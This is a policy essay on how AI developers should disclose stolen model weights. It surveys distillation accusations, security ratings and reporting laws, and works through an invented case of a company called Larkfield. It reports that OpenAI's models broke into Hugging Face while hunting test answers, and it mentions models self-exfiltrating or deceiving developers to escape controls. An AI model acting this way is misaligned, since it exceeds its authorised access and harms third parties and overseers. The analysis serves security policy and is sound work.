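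Anthropic has been much quicker to report what other people do with Claude, its AI model. In November 2025 it announced that a group it believed with high confidence to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and had got into a small number of them. Anthropic had noticed the campaign in mid-September, closed the accounts and warned the organisations. The attackers were users who had misrepresented the purpose of their work to get Claude's help, and they had not broken into Anthropic itself.

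Anthropic published no indicators of compromise with its report, and several security researchers complained that defenders could not use it to check their own networks. Outsiders could not check the attribution either. Google's 2010 disclosure had the same problem. Anthropic had a partial excuse, because much of its evidence was conversations with Claude that could expose the victims. It could still have published some of the attackers' network addresses, or explained why none were worth publishing.

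Its other accusations concern distillation, in which a developer sends another company's model a huge number of prompts, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. The new model has different weights and learns only from the answers the developer collected. The original model stays on its owner's servers, and the owner can close the accounts used to send the prompts. Someone who steals the weights has the original itself and can strip out its safeguards, many of which are stored in the weights, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out.

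In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, of creating more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and using them for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek in a 12 February letter to a congressional committee. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* noted that many people accuse the American companies of training on other people's work without permission. That objection is relevant to how much sympathy the companies deserve but doesn't affect whether their accusations are true.

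In a September threat report, Anthropic linked some 151 million queries to model training at Alibaba, the Chinese internet company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude*. Anthropic also described users in China who had worked on weapons software with Claude, and tied one of them to a defence manufacturer based on the account's activity.

By then the US government had taken up the distillation complaint. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, said the government had evidence that Moonshot had improperly used American models to build its newest one, Kimi K3. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. Shepard and Eastland reported in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that Beijing had warned it would respond to any penalties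 with its own.

eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported that on 8 September the three agencies published a joint advisory about six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. The agencies wrote that the companies had been distilling American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying the government ordered it. China's foreign ministry told the United States to "refrain from making unfounded accusations or smears", according to the Associated Press' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

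Anthropic's February accusation had official backing within about seven months, which was more support than Google got in 2010. This was partly because the US government had come to see AI as a contest with China, and partly because distillation by named companies is easier to discuss in public than espionage. Outsiders can't tell how much of the agencies' evidence came from the AI companies, so the advisory may be less independent than it looks.

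Anthropic also had an interest in making the accusation. It competes with these companies, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants tighter controls on chip sales to China and action against distillation. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said the company was lobbying to hold back Chinese competitors, which Amodei denied. Anthropic also risked little in China, where it does not offer Claude.

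These disclosures are a poor guide for a company that might have to announce a weight theft. Anthropic could study distillation in its own records, which held the accounts, the prompts and often the payments. An intruder who steals weights can delete logs, and the company may never find out where the copy went. A weight theft is also more embarrassing to announce, because the company has to tell customers that its security failed, whereas a report of distillation suggests that rivals envy its product.

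Politicians tend to blur the distinction between stealing a model's weights and copying its answers. In a joint report with the House's select committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest American models' answers. The chairmen called this "stolen intelligence" in the foreword. None of the report's five findings is about weight theft, though a reader could easily take the phrase to mean that someone had already stolen the weights. The committees also prepared a classified annex.

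### Hugging Face discloses an attack without naming the attacker

Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for much of the AI industry, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that someone had broken into its systems a few days earlier, but did not say who. OpenAI came forward the following week, as Lupa.cz reported in *AI agenti OpenAI "utekli" z testovacího prostředí a hackli službu Hugging Face*. It announced on 21 July that its own models had broken in while looking for the answers to a test of their hacking skills, according to Monroy (2026), in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*.

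If Hugging Face had named a foreign state as the attacker on the 16th, it would have been wrong and would have had to withdraw the claim within a week. A foreign state would have been a natural guess, because the attack was skilled and persistent, the company had access to valuable AI models, and American officials were accusing Chinese companies of copying such models at the time.

An attacker's style, which FireEye cited as evidence in 2020, is a weaker sign of a state attack now that software can produce the same skill and persistence without a government behind it. To blame a state, an investigator has to rule out AI agents as well as criminals and contractors, and needs evidence of who was running any agents.

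Hugging Face lost nothing obvious by waiting to identify the attacker, since it could disclose the attack without knowing who was behind it. But the case is unusual because the party responsible had its own records of the attack and came forward. A foreign intelligence service would not have done that, so a victim that waits until it is certain that one was responsible may wait for years.

During its investigation, Hugging Face wanted to use AI models to analyze the attack, but the safeguards on leading commercial models blocked the work because it looked like an attack. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported that Hugging Face instead used open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A large AI company could use its own models without those safeguards, but a smaller victim should probably prepare for this problem in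 advance.

Within two days of OpenAI's announcement, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reported calls for greater transparency. The FBI declined to comment. In August a group of states wrote to OpenAI, and on the 24th the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena, accusing the company of a "complete lack of oversight". The subpoena defined the incident using OpenAI's blog post and Hugging Face's technical timeline, then extended the definition to any other unauthorised access by OpenAI's models that month.

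OpenAI was responsible for this break-in, whereas a company whose model weights are stolen is the victim and could expect gentler treatment. Its lawyers would still notice that investigators had used the public accounts as a starting point, which gives the company a reason to publish less. OpenAI, however, would have found it hard to stay silent once Hugging Face had spoken publicly.

### Questions from Congress and ratings of the companies' security

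On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House's select committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to gain illegal access to the companies' model weights, and for details of the companies' defences. He argued that theft by China could wipe out America's lead in AI, and that theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger all humanity.

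Khanna's request was sensible because failed attempts would show how hard thieves are trying, even if none has succeeded. But his party was in the minority, so he could not force the companies to answer. They did not immediately respond when Alper asked them for comment, and none appears to have published a reply since. They may have answered Khanna privately, which would be useful to Congress but would not add to the public record.

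Some evidence about the defences came out anyway. On 4 December the Financial Times reported on how OpenAI and Anthropic rate on a scale that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published in 2024. The scale has five security levels, each defined by the strongest attackers that a company's protections should be able to stop:

| Level | Attackers the protections should stop |
|---|---|
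| 1 | amateurs |
| 2 | professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | organised criminals and insiders |
| 4 | routine operations by leading state hacking services |
| 5 | the highest-priority operations of the most capable states |

Two people familiar with the matter said both companies were at level 3 or just below it, but Daily Sabah noted that Reuters could not verify this. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the companies' security, said on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". UDN's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭大陸駭客入侵風險高* identifies her as head of research at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank.

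Anthropic answered that RAND had made the assessments without access to its systems, according to Khaleej Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). The company added that it limits what it publishes about its security to avoid helping attackers. An outsider may miss protections that a company keeps secret, so the rating could be too low, but that secrecy also prevents outsiders from confirming a better one.

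Anthropic had already agreed with its critics on the main question. Gupta reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* that the company acknowledged in an August risk report that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced methods. Anthropic did not believe that any leading developer had reached the required level. This is stronger evidence than the leaked rating, because a company has little reason to understate its own security. It also means that the absence of a publicly known weight theft can't be explained by assuming that the companies would have stopped a determined state.

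Better protection would be slow and expensive. Rosen said it would require cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access to the weights, all of which slows work on improving models. Bengio and colleagues thought some measures could come fairly quickly but securing buildings and hardware supplies would probably take years. Companies also lack governments' secret intelligence about attackers, and Rosen wants the US government to share it with them. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought the companies could do a lot more themselves and "should frankly be required to".

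## What the precedents imply for announcing a weight theft

A determined state could probably steal a leading model's weights, so companies that build such models should decide in advance how they would announce a theft. The disclosures by Google, RSA, FireEye and F5 offer some guidance, but those companies lost other kinds of property, and each could act after the theft to limit how the thief used it.

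### How weights differ from other stolen property

| Stolen property | Can the owner make the copy useless? | Can anyone see the thief using it? | Can the thief use it at once? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | partly, by fixing flaws in the product | only when he attacks a running product | no, he has to study it first |
| Login secrets | yes, by replacing them | often, in the owner's logs | yes |
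| Attack tools | no, but others can learn to block them | yes, on machines that someone defends | yes |
| Model weights | no | rarely | yes, with enough computing power |

Login secrets are the easiest loss to repair, because a stolen password stops working once the owner changes it. A developer can't disable stolen weights in this way. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists five ways to restrict a model that proves dangerous after release: blocking certain users, limiting how often people use the model, removing some of its abilities, forbidding some uses and shutting it down. All five require the developer to control access to the model, and it can't control access to a stolen copy.

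A thief can also remove the safeguards cheaply. The House Committee on Homeland Security put the cost at a few thousand dollars of computing for a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu. Zhipu publishes its weights, but someone who had stolen another company's weights could remove the safeguards from those too.

If the thief sold access to the stolen model, its developer might recognise it by asking questions that it answers in unusual ways. If an intelligence service ran the model in its own building, the developer would have nothing to examine. A thief could also pass the model on. The committee warned that people can download a published model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products, and that finding these adapted versions is much harder than finding a piece of equipment.

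The thief's advantage shrinks with time. According to the committee, an American developer reported in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyber attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld five months earlier. If free models catch up that quickly, a stolen model's hacking skill is exceptional for only a few months. But this is one company's finding about one kind of skill, and a thief may also learn things from the weights that help him build his next model.

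Stolen weights, like stolen source code, can help a thief find weaknesses in the version still in use. He can search his copy for prompts that defeat its safeguards, then try them on the version the developer still offers to customers. The developer can retrain or replace that version, much as Google changed Gaia, its password system. This protects the developer's service but doesn't affect the stolen copy.

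### Which of the older lessons still apply

A weight theft creates two dangers that call for different warnings. The first is that the intruders may also be inside other developers' networks. The lesson of Aurora applies directly to this danger. The developer can warn the others privately, as Google did, and give them the indicators of compromise that Google's post lacked. In O'Brien and colleagues' example of a crisis, the company also informs CISA and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

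The other danger is the copied model itself. If someone later uses it to attack a hospital or a bank, indicators from the break-in won't help the target, because the attack will come from different machines and use different software. Such organisations can only prepare if they know what the model can do.

A test that Zvi Mowshowitz described in his newsletter, thezvi, in November 2026 shows how useful that information could be. Zhipu's GLM 5.3 broke into the Firefox browser for about $1,000, using flaws for which Firefox's makers had announced fixes but not yet shipped them. This worked on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, although similar attempts on Chrome failed. If a thief had taken a model with this ability while the ability was still rare, browser makers would have known to shorten the gap between announcing a fix and shipping it from a warning that described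 the ability, but not from one that said only that thieves had taken "a highly capable model."

The developer should publish test results as well as describing the danger in words, because even specialists disagree about how dangerous a model is. In June 2026 the US government flagged Anthropic models as dangerous because of a jailbreak, a way round their safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic called the weaknesses minor and said that rival models could do the same things without a jailbreak. Alex Stamos, who had investigated Aurora for several of its victims, organised a letter in which dozens of security executives took much the same view. After a theft, a developer would also have a strong interest in describing its model as harmless.

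Criminals could also learn from exact test results what to try, and a thief could learn which of the model's skills are worth developing. But a thief who has the model can test it himself, and companies already publish many such results when they release a model. The developer could leave out the few results that work as instructions and send them only to governments.

F5 probably delayed its announcement because its software updates weren't ready, but an update can't undo the theft of a model. An AI developer may still need a few days to lock the intruders out, warn other developers and try to seize the server holding the copy. It would struggle to justify waiting 67 days, as F5 did, for those reasons.

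RSA's case shows that customers need to know what the thief took, and Microsoft's shows that a company should correct a wrong explanation as soon as it stops believing it. Both lessons apply to model weights as much as to tokens or keys.

### What the law requires

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced AI models, and the European Union has a code of practice. The SEC's rule on break-ins covers any listed company.

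| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | a weight theft that results in death or bodily injury | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services | no |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | the same | 72 hours after the company has reason to believe it happened | an office in the Department of Financial Services | no |
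| Illinois, SB 315 (from 1 January 2027) | the same | 72 hours, as in New York | the state's emergency agency and its attorney general | no |
| EU code of practice | a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights | 5 days after the company becomes aware | the EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | no |
| SEC, Item 1.05 | a material incident at a listed company | 4 business days after the company judges it material | SEC | yes |

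California's SB 53 does not require a company to report a weight theft if nobody is killed or injured. The law defines a "critical safety incident" to include the "exfiltration of" a model's weights only where it "results in death or bodily injury" (*California SB 53*, 2025, in AGORA, a database of AI laws). Lawmakers added that condition late, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, a summary of the final version.

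New York's legislators first chose a broader rule. According to the National Law Review, the law that the governor signed in December 2025 would have required companies to report a theft of weights if the theft gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes an amendment, negotiated with the governor, that lawmakers introduced a few weeks later. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has California's injury condition, as does the Illinois bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* called the three states' definitions nearly identical and noted that OpenAI had endorsed the approach. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms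 the 72-hour deadline in the final Illinois act, and a summary by the technology distributor Carahsoft gives the starting date.

The definition also covers "unauthorized access" to weights, so the condition sensibly spares companies from reporting every employee who opens the wrong file. But lawmakers could have applied the condition only to unauthorized access and required a report whenever a full copy leaves the company.

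As it stands, the condition depends on something the developer is unlikely to find out. If someone uses a stolen model to attack a hospital and a patient dies, the developer has to report the theft because it resulted in a death. But the developer will seldom know that the attacker used its model. The states would hear of the theft only after the harm had happened, if at all.

All three laws require a company to warn the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But a theft that hasn't yet hurt anyone isn't a critical safety incident, so on a literal reading the company doesn't have to warn anyone, even if it expects deaths. A court might read the law more broadly, and a sensible company would call the police anyway.

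A weight theft carried out by AI agents might count even if no one is injured, because the laws also cover harm from a "catastrophic risk", which can mean more than $1 billion in lost property if a model attacks or steals without meaningful human supervision. But it is unclear whether copying weights is a "loss" when the owner still has the original. A fall in the owner's share price would not count, according to a California State Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53. The laws also cover a model that deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, so some thefts by the model itself would qualify.

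The three laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the company manages it, unless the company spoke reasonably and in good faith. Large developers must publish their practices for securing unreleased weights. A company whose weights were stolen could therefore break the law by continuing to assure the public that they were safe, even though it never had to report the theft.

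The EU's approach is more direct. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the relevant part of the code, lists the "(self-)exfiltration of model weights" as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach, whether or not anyone is hurt. A developer must report within five days if it suspects a breach "with reasonable likelihood", so it can't wait for proof. It must then send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. But stolen weights can't be recovered, and the code does not define when such a theft counts as resolved, so on a strict reading a company might have to send updates for years.

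The code is voluntary. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a company may show in other ways that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act against developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. The Commission describes the code's safety chapter as relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. The experts who drafted the chapter assumed there would be about 5 to 15 such companies.

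California and New York plan to publish yearly summaries of incidents without naming the companies, but with only a dozen developers to choose from, readers could easily guess which one had lost its best model.

None of these five rules requires a company to name the attacker.

### Which developers have to tell investors

Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are publicly traded, so Item 1.05 applies to them. Anthropic announced that it had confidentially sent the SEC a draft S-1, the document a company files before first selling shares to the public. By early November 2026 an amended version was public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* described Anthropic as racing OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, to the stock market. Mowshowitz reported in November that OpenAI was having trouble raising money, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

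A company that has filed but not yet sold shares doesn't have a four-day deadline. But it can't lawfully sell shares with a prospectus that leaves out a material fact, so it would have to disclose a material theft before the sale or postpone it. Anthropic's filing already includes alarming disclosures, such as a warning, quoted by Mowshowitz, that the company might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically faster progress caused by AI.

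A private company with no plans to sell shares has no such deadline. If the theft of its model hurts nobody, the American laws in the table do not require it to tell anyone.

### An invented theft, day by day

Suppose an American company called Larkfield has listed shares, follows the EU code and has a model that all three state laws cover. In March 2027 it discovers that someone has copied the model.

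- **Monday 1 March.** An alert shows that 700 gigabytes of encrypted data have left a storage system for a rented server abroad. Larkfield cuts the system off from outside networks, saves its logs and calls the FBI. The New York Times let its intruders carry on while it looked for their back doors, but Larkfield can't risk losing another model.
- **Tuesday 2 March.** Engineers match the transfers to the model's files and conclude that a full copy has gone. The EU's five days begin at the latest now, and arguably began on Monday.
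- **Wednesday 3 March.** Foreign police seize the rented server, but the thief has already moved the files. The server's settings contain addresses at two other AI developers. Larkfield calls both and gives them its indicators.
- **Friday 5 March.** The 72 hours in New York and Illinois run out. Nobody has been hurt, so Larkfield owes neither state a report. Its board decides that the theft is material.
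- **Sunday 7 March.** Larkfield's first report to the EU's AI Office is due.
- **Thursday 11 March.** Its filing with the SEC is due, and the public learns of the theft.
- **Wednesday 17 March.** California's 15 days run out. Larkfield owes no report there either.
- **Sunday 4 April.** Its first update to the AI Office is due.

Regulators in Brussels therefore learn of the theft four days before the American public. California, where many AI companies are based, may never get a report. If the intruders had also taken customers' personal data, Larkfield would also have had to notify European data protection authorities within 72 hours.

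The US Attorney General could postpone the public filing, at first until 10 April, if announcing the theft would create a substantial danger. The FBI might ask for this if it were secretly following the thieves as they moved the copy. Without such an operation, Larkfield would have a weaker case for delay than F5 did, because Larkfield has no updates to prepare.

An ordinary police officer or cyber specialist who takes Larkfield's first call may not understand what the loss means. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) lists theft of weights by a foreign attacker as one of three emergencies the US government should plan for. It recommends regular drills and at least one hotline staffed by people trained to recognise AI emergencies. It also warns that the government may be much less able to respond once someone has stolen the weights. A company can prepare by asking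 in advance whom it should call.

By 11 March, Larkfield's investigators have some evidence about who the intruders were. The intruders' back door shares code with a program that two security companies have connected to one country's intelligence service. One of the control servers had been used in an attack on a defence company the year before, and the intruders were most active during that country's office hours.

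Other evidence weakens the case against the intelligence service. Several groups have used the program, as happened with Hydraq, the back door used against Google. AI agents seem to have done much of the work, and whoever ran them could have had them work at any hours. Nobody has traced a connection beyond the rented servers. The investigators think it 70 percent likely that the intelligence service was responsible and 10 percent likely that another state was, which leaves 20 percent for criminals and everyone else.

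### Three ways to announce it

Larkfield could announce the theft and say nothing about the thief. It would say when it discovered the theft, which model was stolen, what that model can do without its safeguards, and whether customer data was also taken. It would publish indicators of compromise and, once it had closed the route the intruders used, explain how they got in. This would give other developers and possible targets nearly everything they can use. The drawback is that reporters will ask who did it and soon find an official willing to guess, as they did with FireEye and F5. Larkfield should answer that it is investigating and doesn't yet know.

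Larkfield could also blame an unnamed state, as FireEye and F5 did. This would tell governments that a capable rival probably has the copy and that it is less likely to appear for sale. The investigators think there is an 80 percent chance that a state was responsible, so Larkfield would risk being wrong. The claim would also give the public little, because nobody outside could check it and other developers couldn't use it to look for the intruders. It would make Larkfield look better, since people blame a company less for losing to a state than to a teenager.

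In the third announcement, Larkfield names the country and publishes the evidence. Defenders could compare the traces found at Larkfield with their own and study the group's earlier attacks. Other governments could judge whether to act. But the investigators estimate a three-in-ten chance that Larkfield would be accusing the wrong party. Explaining its reasoning would also show the thieves which traces the investigators had used to identify them.

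On 11 March, Larkfield should choose the first option. It loses little by waiting to name anyone, because the indicators work whoever the thief is. If evidence from other victims or a government raises its confidence to, say, 95 percent, it can move to the third option, and should then state its confidence and name the most likely alternative. The second option makes sense mainly when a company has strong evidence that it can't publish, which Larkfield does not have.

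### The case for naming the thief, and the case against

Supporters of naming the attacker hope to put pressure on it. Mandiant's report interrupted APT1's work for about five months. A pause like that could protect other developers while they improved their defences, but it would not get the stolen model back. APT1 had to keep returning to its victims' networks for new documents, whereas someone who has copied a full set of weights can use them indefinitely.

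Publicly naming the thief might influence what it does with the copy. A government known to have the model may face blame for any attack made with it, so it has a reason to keep the model from criminals. This is a guess, because no state has yet faced such an accusation.

A state with the weights could also retaliate in a new way, by publishing them for anyone to use, including the developer's competitors. The state would lose its own advantage and might confirm its guilt, so this is unlikely while the model is still better than the free ones. The risk increases as the model ages, because the state then has less to lose.

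Commercial retaliation depends on how much business the company has to lose in the country it accuses. Anthropic has few customers in China, and Microsoft, which has more, still accused a group there.

Naming the attacker helps other victims less than supporters of naming often suggest. A security team can search its logs for a network address without knowing whose it is. The group's name is useful if investigators have already published its methods, because defenders can then look for other tools it has used. But Larkfield can say that the traces resemble those of a known group without claiming that a government sent the attackers.

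A mistaken accusation could also do more harm now than in 2010. American officials have already discussed sanctions over distillation alone, so a false accusation of weight theft could lead to sanctions or even a retaliatory cyber attack against an innocent country. Hugging Face avoided this mistake by not guessing who had attacked it.

A company that blames a state for a theft may also be suspected of excusing its own weak security. The EU code defines one class of attacker as non-state groups roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. This makes blaming a state tempting, because people may assume that a state's attack was stronger than that, even though states also use ordinary methods.

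The best way for Larkfield to answer this suspicion is to say, alongside any claim about the attacker, which protections failed, what kind of attacker they were meant to stop and how long the intruders were inside. If a contractor's password was enough to reach the weights, readers will see that the attacker's nationality explains little.

The government may also want to decide whether and when to name the thief. It can compare the company's evidence with intercepted messages and prepare charges or sanctions to go with the accusation. It may want to stay silent to keep watching the thief, or it may have a poor reason for silence, such as protecting a trade negotiation.

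The company should listen to the first kind of reason, and tell officials in advance if it intends to name anyone. It does not need their permission to publish its own evidence. But accepting their help may limit what it can publish, because it can't reveal secret intelligence they share and may later struggle to prove which facts it already knew. Larkfield should therefore write a dated summary of its own findings before it receives any secret briefing.

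### Whether a lab has Google's freedom to act

Google could risk offending a government because its founders controlled it, it earned little in China, and it did not need outside money. It briefed the US government in advance, but there is no sign that it asked for approval.

An AI company today often depends on officials in its own country, which Google hardly did in 2010. In 2026, after Anthropic refused to remove guardrails from its models as the Trump administration wanted, the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, according to Tom's Hardware. A few months later, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares, the government flagged its models as dangerous. A company in this position might hesitate to announce a theft that officials wanted kept quiet. It might also feel pressure to accuse a country before it had the evidence, if the accusation suited the government.

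The company could also lose control of its product by announcing a theft. If it warns the public how dangerous its model is in a thief's hands, officials may ask whether it should keep offering the model, or whether it can protect the next one. This gives the company a reason to play down what the thief can do, which is what other people most need to know.

A company may also delay announcing a theft for fear of losing investors. OpenAI and Anthropic need enormous sums to build data centres, and after a theft some investors would question paying for the next model if a rival can copy it. F5's shares fell sharply even though it had lost only part of its source code. A company about to go public has the strongest motive for delay, but also the clearest legal reason not to hide a material loss.

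Such companies still have some power. Anthropic's valuation was close to $1 trillion even after its quarrel with the Pentagon, so it could evidently defy part of the government and still find investors. It is also freer than Google was to accuse a Chinese attacker, though less free to contradict the US government.

A company can protect some of its independence by deciding early what it will disclose. Its board could publicly commit to announcing any theft of a full set of weights within a fixed number of days, unless the Attorney General formally asks for a delay. An official who wanted silence would then have to put the request in writing, and an executive worried about the share price would have to break a published promise. The board could set a separate standard for naming an attacker, such as agreement between two outside investigators. Larkfield's directors could adopt both rules much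 more easily in February than on 5 March.
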